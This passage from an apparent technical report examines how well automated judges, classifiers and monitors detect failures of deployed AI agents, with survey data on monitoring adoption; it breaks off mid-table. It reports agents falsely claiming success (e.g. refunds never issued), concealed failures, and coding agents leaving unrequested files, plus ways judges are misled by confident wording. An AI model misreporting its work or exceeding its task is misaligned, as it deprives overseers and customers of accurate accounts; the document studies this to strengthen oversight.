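Medical surveys have the same difficulty. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa tested positive on a rapid HIV test, a rate of 5.3%. Correcting for test error reduced this to 2.4%. The corrected estimate had a standard error of 3.7 points, mainly because the test's specificity was estimated from only 32 uninfected people. *Two-stage lot quality assurance sampling framework for monitoring and evaluation* reports that, in tropical disease surveys with five sites and a prevalence near 2%, raising specificity from 98% to 99.9% cut the number of people needed at each site from about 1,300 to 400.

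The reported rate is almost useless for a failure as rare as 1 in 10,000, because such failures add one flag a month to about 500 false alarms. The number of false alarms commonly varies by 20 or more from month to month by chance.

### When the scorer reports zero

If the judge flags nothing, the reported rate is zero and the numerator of the Rogan-Gladen fraction becomes specificity − 1, which is never positive. The estimate is then zero or negative whatever the true rate. Multiplying the reported rate by a correction factor also gives zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a zero from an automated gate cannot limit the true rate without independent human evidence.

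If the judge flags none of 50,000 conversations, the retailer should also be suspicious of the judge, because at a specificity of 0.99 it should raise about 500 false alarms. Its criteria for flagging may have become much stricter, or it may have stopped working.

A more informative kind of quiet is a month in which the judge raises its usual alerts, staff read all of them, and none turns out to be real. If the true failure rate is p and the sensitivity is s, each scored conversation has a p × s chance of producing a confirmed failure. The chance of no confirmed failures in n conversations is

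(1 − p × s)^n ≈ e^(−n × p × s)

By convention, analysts look for the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, that happens when n × p × s = 3. The upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is therefore

upper limit = 3 / (n × s)

With a perfect scorer, s is 1 and the limit is 3/n. This is the "rule of three", which drug-safety analysts use when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. For 50,000 conversations, the perfect-scorer limit is 0.6 in 10,000. At a sensitivity of 0.20, it is 3 in 10,000, which would allow 300 false refunds a month. If there were 100 a month, as in the earlier example, the scorer would find none in the sample about 37% of the time.

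*REal-time Assessment of Community Transmission (REACT) of SARS-CoV-2 virus* makes a similar adjustment in its plan for England's REACT survey of COVID-19. It assumes that the test catches 65% of infections and calculates that 476 negative tests in one local authority would exclude a prevalence above 1.2%.

If staff read only a random tenth of the alerts and confirm none, the retailer also has to divide the limit by one-tenth, which raises it to 30 in 10,000, or 3,000 false refunds a month.

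The 95% figure is not the probability that the true rate is below the limit, because that probability also depends on how likely the retailer thought the failure was before it looked. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) describes how veterinary authorities calculate such a probability to show that cattle are free of a disease. They choose a prevalence, estimate how likely the surveillance would be to miss the disease at that prevalence, and update their earlier belief with Bayes' theorem.

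Suppose the retailer starts out thinking that its agent is equally likely to invent refunds at a rate of 1 in 10,000 or never to invent them. If staff read every alert for a month and confirm none, the probability that the agent invents refunds falls from 50% to 27%. If they read only a tenth of the alerts and confirm none, it falls to 47.5%, so the retailer has learned almost nothing.

### Clustered and concealed failures

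These calculations treat scored conversations as independent and equally likely to fail. But false refunds may cluster, for example if they happen only when the payment service goes down for an afternoon every few months. A random sample of one month's conversations still represents that month fairly, but it is a poor guide to the next, because 50,000 conversations from a month without an outage contain no information about how the agent behaves during one.

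Clustering also matters if the tool counts replies rather than conversations. Suppose the retailer scores 50,000 replies from 5,000 conversations, the agent stays wrong once it goes wrong, and the judge gives every reply in a conversation the same verdict. The retailer then has only 5,000 independent cases, and the limit rises from 3 to 30 in 10,000.

A judge's average sensitivity can hide a type of failure that it never catches. A sensitivity of 0.20 might mean that the judge has a one-in-five chance of catching any false refund, or that it catches every case with an error code in the trace (a fifth of the total) and misses every case in which the refund function reworded the error. If the second is true, a month with no flags is good evidence that error-code cases are rare but no evidence about the reworded ones, which the same judge would miss again if it were rerun.

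Failures that an agent successfully conceals are even harder to bound, because the retailer measures the judge's sensitivity only on failures that somebody has already found. If the judge cannot recognise concealed failures, its sensitivity to them is zero, and the rule of three sets no upper limit on their rate.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) distinguishes between failures that look like normal operation in every available signal and failures that a deployer could detect but has no check for. The retailer could detect a false refund by checking the payment ledger. It may not be able to tell whether the agent lost track of the payment error or covered it up, since either could leave the same trace.

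Finally, the judge's error rates have to stay the same after the retailer measures them. They can change with a new judge model, a new agent model or a shift in what customers ask. Dobi and colleagues found double-digit differences in sensitivity between the language models they tried as labellers, and they consider it essential to test against expert labels again at every model update.

### How much human labels recover

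Researchers have proposed several ways to combine a small set of human labels with many judge scores. These methods do better than the plain Rogan-Gladen correction in many tests, but they cannot make up for a very poor judge.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a deployer can get a model comparison wrong by measuring a judge's error rates on one model and reusing them for another. Fiedler tested two judges on exam answers from two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. With shared error rates and Mistral Large as the judge, the Rogan-Gladen estimator put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded any lead. The judge was much better at grading Qwen 2.5 than Gemma 3. A retailer that replaced its agent's model but kept the judge's old error rates could mistake an improvement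 for a decline.

Fiedler's preferred method is PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference. It starts with the failure rate in a human-labelled sample of the model's own outputs, then adjusts it:

estimate = human-labelled rate + λ × (judge's rate on production traffic − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

In PPI++, the weight λ depends on how informative the judge is. If the judge is useless, λ falls to zero and the estimate is the human result. With the same judge, the Rogan-Gladen denominator approaches zero and the estimate becomes unstable. In the biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overstated its lead at 13 to 15 points. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity, with intervals, alongside corrected scores, and making weaker claims when these are poor.

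In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together. They use human labels to set a plausible range for each error rate and keep the estimate within it. This adds some bias but makes the results less variable. The method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they allowed the judge's error rates to vary with its confidence. The largest gains came when human labels were scarce.

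Sometimes a deployer only needs to know whether the failure rate is below a tolerable limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) provides a test that assumes the rate is too high unless the evidence is strong enough to reject that assumption. Adding judge scores to human labels makes the test more powerful, but only if the judge is good enough.

Even a weak judge can save reviewers a lot of reading. If staff read 500 random conversations and find no false refunds, the rule of three puts the upper limit on their rate at 60 in 10,000 conversations. If staff instead read 500 alerts from a judge with a sensitivity of 0.20 and a specificity of 0.99, and again find none, the upper limit is 3 in 10,000.

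That advantage depends on knowing the judge's sensitivity, which is hard to measure for a rare failure. To collect 100 false refunds from real conversations, the retailer would have to find every one in a month of a million conversations. It would more likely stage them by replaying conversations with a payment error, and staged failures may be easier to spot than real ones. If the judge caught 20 of 100, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from about 13% to 29%. At 13%, the limit would rise to 4.5 in 10,000.

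### Targeted sampling

Testers don't have to sample at random, which is the strongest reply to the arithmetic at the start of this section. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) calculates that uniform sampling would need about 10 million cases to measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million. But it also finds that language models' failures follow patterns, so testers can concentrate on the inputs most likely to cause failures.

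Pinterest samples live content every day to estimate how common violations are. Dobi and colleagues, who work there, give each post a chance of selection that rises with its number of views and its risk score from another model. They then weight each result by the inverse of that chance, so that oversampling risky posts does not inflate the estimate. At the same labelling cost, this raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 compared with sampling by views alone. They do not publish the underlying rates. In their simulations, relying too heavily on the risk score made the estimate worse, because a few low-risk posts with very large weights dominated it.

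The refund agent shows how large the gain could be. Suppose 20,000 of the month's million conversations contain a failed refund call, and these include 80 of the 100 false refunds. The retailer still scores 50,000 conversations, but it chooses all 20,000 with a failed call and a random 30,000 of the rest. The sample then contains about 81 false refunds instead of 5, and the judge flags about 16 instead of 1. If staff still read a tenth of the alerts, the chance that they see at least one real false refund rises from 9.5% to about 80%.

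Other researchers focus their tests on likely failures before release, when they can run a model as often as they like. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) looks for prompts that produced no failure at first but seem likely to produce one if run again. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) samples under conditions that make failures more common, then estimates how often they occur in the model of interest. Direct sampling with the same number of labels found no failures for most of the models and failure types tested. But some of ALE's estimates were far too low or far too high where the amplified failures had little in common with the real ones.

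Targeting on live traffic carries a similar risk. If the refund function rewords payment errors, those conversations show no failed call, so the retailer samples them lightly and their chance of being scored drops from 5% to about 3%. Dobi and colleagues give every post some chance of selection, including posts without a risk score. A retailer that targets failed refund calls likewise needs to keep sampling the rest of its traffic, because the targeting can miss errors like these.

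## What surveys and customer telemetry show about use

The retailer in these examples scores at least some of its live conversations, but many real deployers do not. In one survey from late 2025, nearly all respondents with agents in production said they had some way to observe them, but fewer than half said they ran online evaluations.

Those figures come from LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* (2026). LangChain collected 1,340 responses between 18 November and 2 December 2025, and the published version is dated June 2026.

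| Practice | All respondents | Respondents with agents in production |
|---|---|---|
| Some form of observability | 89% | 94% |
| Tracing of individual steps and tool calls | 62% | 71.5% |
| Online evaluation | 37.3% | 44.8% |
| No evaluation of any kind | 29.5% | 22.8% |

### The gap between tracing and online evaluation

Among respondents with agents in production, 94% have some observability and 44.8% run online evaluation, so at least 49% have observability without online evaluation. Since 71.5% trace individual steps and tool calls, at least about 27% do so without scoring live outputs. If one of these businesses ran the refund agent, its trace might contain both the payment error and, if content recording was on, the false reply, but no automatic scorer would compare them.

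The gap is unsurprising because writing rubrics and paying for judges take more effort than installing standard instrumentation. Offline evaluation (52.4% of all respondents) was more common than online evaluation, and LangChain suggests that teams find offline evaluation easier to start with.

Respondents may have understood the terms loosely. Only 57.3% had agents in production. If the same people answered every question, about 82% of those without one still reported observability, presumably because they use traces to debug agents during development. About 27% of them also reported online evaluation, although they had no agent in production to score. Some may have been thinking of pilots, or of chatbots that they don't count as agents. Others may have meant something different by "online evaluation", in which case the 37.3% figure is too high.

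The sample probably also inflates LangChain's figures, so online evaluation is probably rarer among deployers in general than the survey suggests. The survey was public, and respondents chose themselves. 63% worked in technology and 10% in financial services, the next largest group. About half worked at companies with fewer than 100 people. Many described agents they had built with LangChain's software, and LangChain sells LangSmith, a tool for tracing and evaluation. With 1,340 responses, the margin of sampling error on the 37.3% is less than three percentage points either way, but it doesn't account for self-selection.

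### Why other surveys report much lower adoption

Grafana Labs, which sells monitoring software, surveys people who monitor applications of every kind. In its *Observability Survey 2025* (2025), 7% of respondents used LLM observability in production and another 47% were investigating it or building a proof of concept. In its *AI in observability in 2026* (2026), 14% used it in production, while 29% said it was not on their radar. LLM observability was the least widely adopted of the seven newer kinds of monitoring in that survey.

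The later article gives the previous year's production figure as 5% rather than 7% and doesn't explain the change, so production use either doubled from 7% or nearly tripled from 5%. Grafana Labs says the new figure is probably the least reliable statistic in the survey because businesses are adopting language models so quickly.

Large companies reported even less use. *The Landscape of Observability in 2026* (2025), a Dimensional Research survey sponsored by the tool vendor Elastic, covers 526 managers and executives who choose or pay for monitoring tools at companies with more than 500 employees. Only 8% said that their company had "fully enabled" LLM observability for its internal generative AI applications. Another 36% were in the process of doing so, and 41% had plans but had not started.

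| Survey | Respondents | What counts as adoption | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 1,340 people, mostly in technology | Some form of observability for agents | 89% |
| Grafana Labs' *4th annual Observability Survey* | 1,363 people who work with monitoring tools | Investigating, building a proof of concept or using in production | 57% |
| Grafana Labs | The same 1,363 people | Using in production | 14% |
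| Dimensional Research | 526 IT decision-makers at larger companies | Fully enabled or in the process of enabling | 44% |
| Dimensional Research | The same 526 people | Fully enabled | 8% |

A likely explanation for the gap between LangChain's 89% and Grafana's 14% is that many of Grafana's respondents had no language-model application to monitor. For example, if only 20 in every 100 had one in production and 14 of those monitored it, adoption would be 14% among all respondents but 70% among those with an application to monitor. Grafana did not publish the share of respondents with an application in production, so the actual rate cannot be calculated. Growth over time cannot explain the gap, because LangChain ran its survey while Grafana was still collecting responses.

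That explanation does not work for the large companies, since only 6% of them said they had no internal generative AI applications. The strict wording, "fully enabled", probably explains much of their low figure. A company that traces three of its ten applications would count as "in process" for Dimensional Research but could tell LangChain that it had some observability. "Internal" is also ambiguous. It could mean applications for employees or applications the company built itself, so a retailer might not know whether to count its refund agent.

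Adoption looks much higher when surveys set a lower threshold for what counts as adoption. About three-quarters of the people in Grafana's 57% were still investigating LLM observability or building a proof of concept, so their employers had nothing in production that could detect a failure.

### Human review in place of automatic scoring

The academic study *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that human review was common. The researchers interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025, and focused on the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. Of the 31 people in this group who answered a question about evaluation, 74% used human review, 52% used model-based methods such as LLM judges, and 42% used rules.

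These figures neither support nor contradict LangChain's 89%, because the questionnaire had no option for tracing or observability. Respondents reported which methods gave them confidence that their system consistently produced high-quality outputs, and their answers did not separate checks on live traffic from tests before release. The human category included red teaming, in which people try to make a system fail. The model-based category included several techniques besides LLM judges, such as comparing answers from different models. With only 31 answers, the 95% interval for the 52% runs from about 35% to 68%.

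The interviews give more detail on how teams catch errors. In many cases, an expert approves the agent's proposed action before it takes effect. Every interviewed team that used an LLM judge also used human reviewers. The judges rated their confidence in each response, and the teams sent experts the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

Many deployers may manage without online evaluation partly because people already check their agents' output. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 52% mainly served employees of the business that ran them. An engineer who reads an agent's diagnosis before changing a server, for example, is checking its output. But 40% of deployed agents mainly served external customers, who may be less able to check. A customer dealing with a refund agent can read its output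 but cannot check it against the payment ledger.

Human review doesn't always find errors quickly either. One interviewed team, which ran an agent for insurance work, learned of some errors only through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test tasks with expected answers and relied instead on methods such as A/B testing, feedback and production monitoring.

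The interviews also suggest that some teams that report tracing in surveys may have gaps in their traces. Seventeen of the 20 teams had written their own agent software instead of using an outside framework. Such teams may have to instrument their tool calls by hand and can miss some.

Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own professional networks and advise against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Their study is better evidence of why teams rely on people than of how many do.

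### Errors in Datadog's customer data

Unlike surveys, telemetry doesn't rely on people to describe their own habits. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* uses 2026 data from more than a thousand customers that send Datadog records of their model calls. In February, 5% of model-call spans had an error, and 60% of those errors came from rate limits, which cap how much a customer can send to a model in a given period. In March, 2% of spans had an error, and rate limits caused nearly 8.4 million errors, almost a third of the total.

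Those numbers imply that there were about 1.3 billion model calls in March, and that rate-limit errors fell from 3% of calls to roughly 0.6% while all other errors fell from 2% to roughly 1.4%. Most of the improvement came from fewer rate-limit errors. Two months are too few to establish a trend.

Datadog sorted the errors by status code into four groups: rate limits (code 429), other codes in the 400s, server and gateway failures, and everything else. The 98% of calls without an error in March would include calls that returned false replies, and all three model calls in the kettle case would fall within that 98%. The error count would also omit the failed refund, because that error was on a tool span and Datadog counted only model calls.

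The 98% is therefore not a success rate, because it does not measure how often a response was wrong or led to an unauthorised action. Rate-limit errors still matter to deployers, because they stop an application from reaching its model and helping users.

Datadog also limited what its researchers could learn from the text. It calculated that system prompts made up 69% of input tokens, estimating token counts by dividing the number of characters by four, which avoided ingesting sensitive data. Message lengths are good enough for that calculation, but nobody could use them to tell whether a reply is true.

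Datadog recommends and sells online evaluation, but none of its seven main findings gives the share of customers that use it. That figure would be more reliable than LangChain's because it would not depend on how respondents understood the question. It would still describe only Datadog's customers, and the company acknowledges that they tend to be serious about software infrastructure and to use cloud services more than most businesses do.

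More than 70% of the organisations used three or more models. Fiedler's tests showed that a judge's error rates can differ greatly from one model to another, so many of them would need to check their judges separately for each model.

### From an installed tool to a detected failure

Self-reported adoption is evidence that a business has installed a tool, but not that anyone reads the tool's output or that the tool detects failures. None of these surveys reports the share of traffic scored, the scorer's sensitivity or the share of alerts reviewed. A retailer that scored 1% of its conversations with a poor judge and ignored every alert would still count towards LangChain's 44.8%.

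Survey answers about software monitoring in general hint at how many warnings staff miss. In the announcement of its 2026 survey, Grafana Labs (2026) reports that 30% of respondents named alert fatigue as the biggest obstacle to responding faster to incidents. Alert fatigue means that staff receive so many alerts that they stop paying attention to them. The next most common answer received just over half as many votes.

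Some businesses also cut back on the data they collect. In the Dimensional Research survey, 31% sampled their data to save money and 33% removed or switched off some of the software that collects it. Only 35% said that customer experience teams used monitoring data, although those teams are likely to hear complaints about missing refunds.

Some teams have few tools that could detect a wrong answer. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) cites research at Microsoft in which many teams had no effective way, beyond basic health checks, to evaluate models with variable outputs. Such a team could still truthfully report having "some form of observability".

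Detection may also require data from outside the application. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) reports on focus groups with 37 practitioners in seven organisations and concludes that effective monitoring needs information about the outside world, including outcomes, as well as about the software. A retailer could answer "yes" to every question about observability without recording whether the customer received her £45.

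## How scorers and guardrails perform on labelled failures

Controlled tests, unlike surveys, can show how many failures a scorer catches, because the researchers already know which runs failed. In the tests so far, LLM judges did well when they compared a short answer with a correct one, but much worse when they had to determine from a long record whether an agent had done its job.

### False success in simulated customer service

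In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied the same kind of failure as the false refund on the kettle. The data came from tau2-bench, a public benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline, retail and telecoms customers. After each conversation, a program checks whether the system is in the state the task required.

Advani collected 9,876 conversations by agents from eight model families, and 1,730 of these conversations ended in failure. In 616 of the failures (36% of failures and 6% of all conversations), the agent's last message claimed success. These false successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. They made up 45% of failures in airline tasks, 47% in retail and 3% in telecoms, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani does not claim that this check caused the difference, because the telecoms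 tasks also differ in other ways.

Advani then tested whether five LLM judges could tell false successes from genuine ones. Each judge classified about 95 false and 105 genuine successes by whether the agent had completed the task and reported its confidence, which Advani converted into a suspicion score.

Advani reports the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine success, with ties counted as half. A perfect judge scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. AUROC does not depend on the alert threshold or on how common failures are, so a deployer cannot use it alone to predict how many alerts to expect.

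The best judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table compares it with GPT-4o.

| What the judge received | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 0.576 | 0.488 |
| The conversation without the agent's last message | 0.640 | 0.521 |
| The whole conversation and a checklist | 0.576 | 0.494 |
| User requests, tool calls and tool results only | 0.605 | 0.545 |
| The whole conversation, with an instruction to go turn by turn | 0.590 | 0.458 |
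| The whole conversation and the task's expected actions | 0.632 | 0.529 |

None of the other three judges (Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) scored above 0.58. With about 200 conversations, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.08, so some of the differences between prompts may be due to chance. All five judges date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models may do better.

The expected actions may have helped Sonnet a little, since it scored 0.632 with them and 0.576 with the whole conversation alone. Advani compares the 0.632 with a score of 0.640 without the expected actions, and argues that the judges had enough information and failed to use it. That comparison is less fair, because the prompt behind the 0.640 also left out the agent's last message. Even with the expected actions, Sonnet ranked more than a third of the pairs the wrong way round.

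### Why a confident reply misleads a judge

Agents mostly write phrases such as "your refund has been processed" after issuing a refund, so such a phrase is usually good evidence of one. A judge that relies on the phrase will miss false successes, in which the agent writes it without issuing the refund. On a completeness scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated conversations with such phrases 0.27 to 0.36 higher than those in which the agent admitted failure.

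In a more direct test, Advani used GPT-4o to rewrite the last message of conversations in which the agent had admitted failure, so that it confidently claimed success. The tool calls stayed the same. The new wording alone changed the verdicts of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11 of 45 cases each, or about a quarter.

Confident wording is probably only part of the problem, since removing the last message raised Sonnet's score only from 0.576 to 0.640. The judge still had to notice that a necessary change had never been made, and a missing tool call is easier to overlook than an error message.

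### Simple text classifiers

Advani also trained classifiers on labelled conversations. The simplest gives each word and pair of words a weight based on how strongly it is associated with false success, then adds up the weights. It takes about a millisecond per conversation, compared with about four seconds for a judge. On tasks absent from the training data, it reached an AUROC of 0.85. A version built from decision trees reached 0.83, as did a much larger neural network.

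The classifiers had an advantage because they learned from hundreds of labelled false successes, while the judges saw none. The labelling method may also have made the classifiers' task easier. Advani identified false successes by searching the last messages of failed conversations for phrases such as "has been processed". Genuine successes did not have to contain such a phrase, so a classifier could gain accuracy just by recognising claims of completion.

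Advani tested for this problem. Removing the 30 most influential words and phrases barely changed the score, and a classifier that never saw the last message still scored 0.92. But these checks appear to have used a random split, in which the same tasks occur in both the training and test data, so a classifier could do well partly by learning which tasks agents tend to fail.

The classifiers transferred well to new models but poorly to new kinds of business:

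| Test conversations | Weighted words | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| From a model absent from training | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| From tasks absent from training | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| From another business (airline to retail, or the reverse) | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| From another business, after 100 labelled examples of each kind | 0.83 | 0.54 |

A retailer that used an airline's classifier would therefore do only slightly better than if it used the best judge. It could retrain the simplest classifier on 100 of its own false successes, but these are so rare that it would struggle to collect that many.

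Advani reports that the decision-tree classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge for the same amount of human review. When each flagged 10% of its conversations, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the judge caught 13%. But false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test set and nearly half of the judge's, so even a perfect judge could have caught only about 22% of them by flagging 10% of its conversations.

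False-alarm rates allow a fairer comparison, and the classifier was still clearly better. The published figures imply that it caught 72% of failures while wrongly flagging about 5% of successes, whereas the judge caught 13% and wrongly flagged about 8%. But the classifier's 72% appears to come from the random split rather than the split by task, so it would probably catch fewer failures on new tasks.

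Half of the classifier's alerts were correct, but only because false successes were so common in the benchmark. If false successes occurred at the retailer's rate of 1 in 10,000 and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, about one alert in 750 would be correct.

### What the AppWorld result measures

Advani's highest score, 0.95, came from AppWorld, a benchmark in which coding agents use simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. The classifier used only the sequence of app calls. Agents that falsely reported success had often read data repeatedly without changing anything, while those that admitted failure had often retried the same change.

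All 1,879 runs in the AppWorld test had failed. The agent reported success in 1,425 of them and failure in 454, so the classifier learned to separate false claims of success from accurate reports of failure. Deployers can already do that by reading what the agent reported. They need to separate false claims of success from true ones, and the test included no true ones.

The judges' best AppWorld score, 0.54, is equally hard to interpret. The judges had to decide whether the agent had completed its task, and the right answer was always no. A judge that always answered no with the same confidence would have scored 0.5. The tau2-bench results are much better evidence on both judges and classifiers.

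For high-stakes uses, Advani recommends checking the agent's claim against the system itself, the kind of check the benchmark's own labels depend on. For the refund agent, this would mean searching the payment ledger.

### Judges with a reference answer

A judge's task is much easier when the judge has the correct answer, called a reference. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) tested agents that collect facts from several web pages and combine them into one structured answer, such as a list of a conference's organisers and their roles. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, compared each answer with a reference that the researchers had verified.

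People checked 50 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 48. The judge caught 42 of 43 wrong answers and accepted six of seven correct ones. With only seven correct answers in the sample, its specificity (the share of correct answers it accepts) could be anywhere from about 42% to nearly 100%.

Because most of the answers were wrong, a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with people 43 times out of 50. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

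kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The judge and the people agreed on 96% of the 50 answers. Each rejected 43, so they would have agreed on about 76% by chance (0.86² + 0.14²). Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, is therefore (0.96 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76), or about 0.83.

The study also shows why a deployer should not rely on completion rates. The best-trained agent produced an answer to 96% of the test questions, but only 33% of its answers were fully correct. On the questions that human annotators had verified, the share of fully correct answers was 14%.

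References take a lot of work to produce. For 350 of the benchmark's tasks, annotators had to open the website, find the relevant pages and write out the answer. References also go out of date. When the researchers checked 3,099 older English-language records against the live web, 1,198 failed.

In production, there is usually no reference answer because customers ask new questions. But some narrower questions do have one. A retailer's returns policy gives the length of the return window, and its payment ledger shows whether a refund went out. A judge or an ordinary program can compare the reply with either.

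A judge with a reference may still score poorly if it has to search for the evidence. In Advani's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the expected actions but scored only 0.632. It had to work out from a whole conversation whether each action had taken place, whereas GPT-4.1-mini only had to compare two answers. The tasks and models also differed, so we can't tell from the two studies how much of the gap this explains.

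### Judges that review a coding agent's conduct

A coding agent can finish its task and still do things that nobody asked for. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents small jobs, such as completing a function, deleting a file or running a test, and looked for 11 kinds of misbehaviour. Ordinary programs measured seven of them, for example by comparing the project's files before and after the run, and LLM judges measured the other four by reading the agents' logs.

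To test the judges, three annotators labelled 200 runs. The table gives each judge's agreement with the majority label, with kappa in brackets.

| Question for the judge | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent read the right files and no others? | 96.5% (0.85) | 85.0% (0.08) | 85.0% (−0.01) |
| Did it follow its instructions? | 72.0% (0.37) | 68.5% (−0.12) | 70.5% (−0.03) |
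| Did it make needless changes to the computing environment? | 92.5% (−0.01) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 74.0% (−0.01) |
| Did it waste computing resources? | 93.5% (−0.02) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 48.0% (0.01) |

Only Gemini 3 Flash showed strong agreement on file access, although Do and colleagues describe the agreement on file access, environment changes and resource use as strong. The judges also had help with file access, because each received a list of the files that the agent should have read.

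The high agreement on environment changes is misleading because such changes were rare. If the annotators found a violation in two of the 200 runs and the judge flagged two different runs, they would agree on the other 196, or 98%, but kappa would be −0.01. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same agreement and kappa. With violations this rare, the negative kappas for Sonnet and Gemini imply that neither judge flagged any run in which the annotators found a violation. There were too few violations to estimate the judges' sensitivity, but the test provides no evidence that they can detect environment damage.

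Do and colleagues attribute the low kappas largely to this rarity. They also found disagreements concentrated in runs with very long logs. They give a similar explanation for the poor results on instructions, where a judge has to follow everything the agent did and decide whether the result meets every requirement.

The programs that compared files found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, left behind files nobody had requested in 79% of the runs where it had to run or test a function. According to the judge, it failed to follow its instructions in only 0.5% of those runs. A deployer that checked only whether the work was done would miss nearly all of these files. Comparing the folder before and after each run would reveal them, provided the deployer knew which files the agent was supposed to create.

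### Locating the faulty step

Engineers need to find where a failed run went wrong, and automated methods have not done this reliably. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) studied systems in which several agents work together. Automated attribution named the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the faulty step in only 14.2%, according to results cited by Dubey (2026) in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*.

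Code can locate some errors much more precisely. One of Dubey's own checks tests whether each tool result has a form the tool can return. In runs where Dubey had corrupted the results or made the agent repeat itself, the check flagged fewer than half of the failures. But in 215 of the 218 runs it flagged, the error had occurred no more than one step earlier, and it raised no false alarms in 1,825 healthy runs. It cannot detect a plausible but wrong value, such as a refund of £54 instead of £45.

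### Warnings during a run

A warning is more useful if it arrives before the agent finishes. Dubey compared three ways to produce an early warning, using 2,823 agent runs.

One detector is a statistical monitor that learns from healthy runs to predict the telemetry of the next step and needs no examples of failure. It adds up its prediction errors and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a level that healthy runs rarely reach. Another is an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which caught 55% of labelled failures and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy runs. The judge caught all 21 cases in which the agent drifted from its goal but only 18% of the cases with corrupted tool results, all of which the monitor caught.

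However, the monitor performed poorly when Dubey calibrated it on runs by one model, Qwen 2.5, and applied it to another, Llama 3.1, on the same tasks. Its AUROC was 0.53, and it raised an alarm on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on healthy Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.89. A retailer that changed its agent's model would therefore have to collect new healthy runs before it could trust the monitor again.

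The monitor also needs time after an error to detect a failure. On other researchers' benchmark, which had 771 failed runs, it caught only 4.8% of failures when set to allow about 5% false alarms. In 61% of those runs, the agent finished within three steps of its first error. The monitor caught 51% of failures when at least nine steps remained after that error. The refund agent makes only three model calls, so its reply would probably reach the customer before the monitor had enough evidence.

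Deliberately introduced failures may also be easier to catch than natural ones. In 30 runs where Dubey introduced no failures, 11 occurred naturally. The monitors caught one of three invented figures and ranked the failed runs no better than chance. Seven other failures were runs that stopped without an answer, and a five-line program that checked for a final answer caught all seven with no false alarms.

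### Code checks against tool results

The third method uses more specific code checks. In one set of tasks, the agent had to collect figures with its tools and report a total. One check recalculated the total from the tool results, and another tested whether the agent had made every necessary call.

Dubey wrote these checks after looking at failures in a first set of runs, then tested them unchanged on 120 new runs. The check on totals caught 54% of the failures, and the two checks together caught 93%. Neither raised a false alarm in 64 healthy runs, but by the rule of three the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 4.7%, or 47,000 in a million conversations. On Llama 3.1, the same checks caught all 110 failures and raised no false alarms in ten healthy runs.

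These results are good, but they come from one researcher's tests on narrow tasks. The checks worked because a program could calculate the right total and the necessary calls were known in advance. The retailer's check is similar because it looks for a claimed refund without a successful refund call, though it still misses reworded errors.

Dubey also tested what to do after an alarm. The software returned 55 failed runs to an earlier step and let the agent try again. When the software identified the failed check for the agent, 45% of the runs succeeded, compared with 16% when the agent retried without that information. Adding more detail about the error, including the correct total in some cases, did not raise the success rate further. A retailer would have to be careful with refunds, because returning a conversation to an earlier step does not reverse a payment, and a second attempt could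 pay the customer twice.

### Permission limits as guardrails

Do and colleagues also tested one kind of guardrail, permission limits enforced by a system called Progent. For each type of task, they specified which file operations the agent could perform. For example, an agent asked to complete a function could modify the file containing that function but could not create, delete or change any other files.

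They compared these limits with written rules in the agent's prompt, such as an instruction to change only what the task required. Both tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash in two agent frameworks, smolagents and OpenHands.

| | Unwanted edits, smolagents | Unwanted edits, OpenHands | Instructions not followed, smolagents | Instructions not followed, OpenHands |
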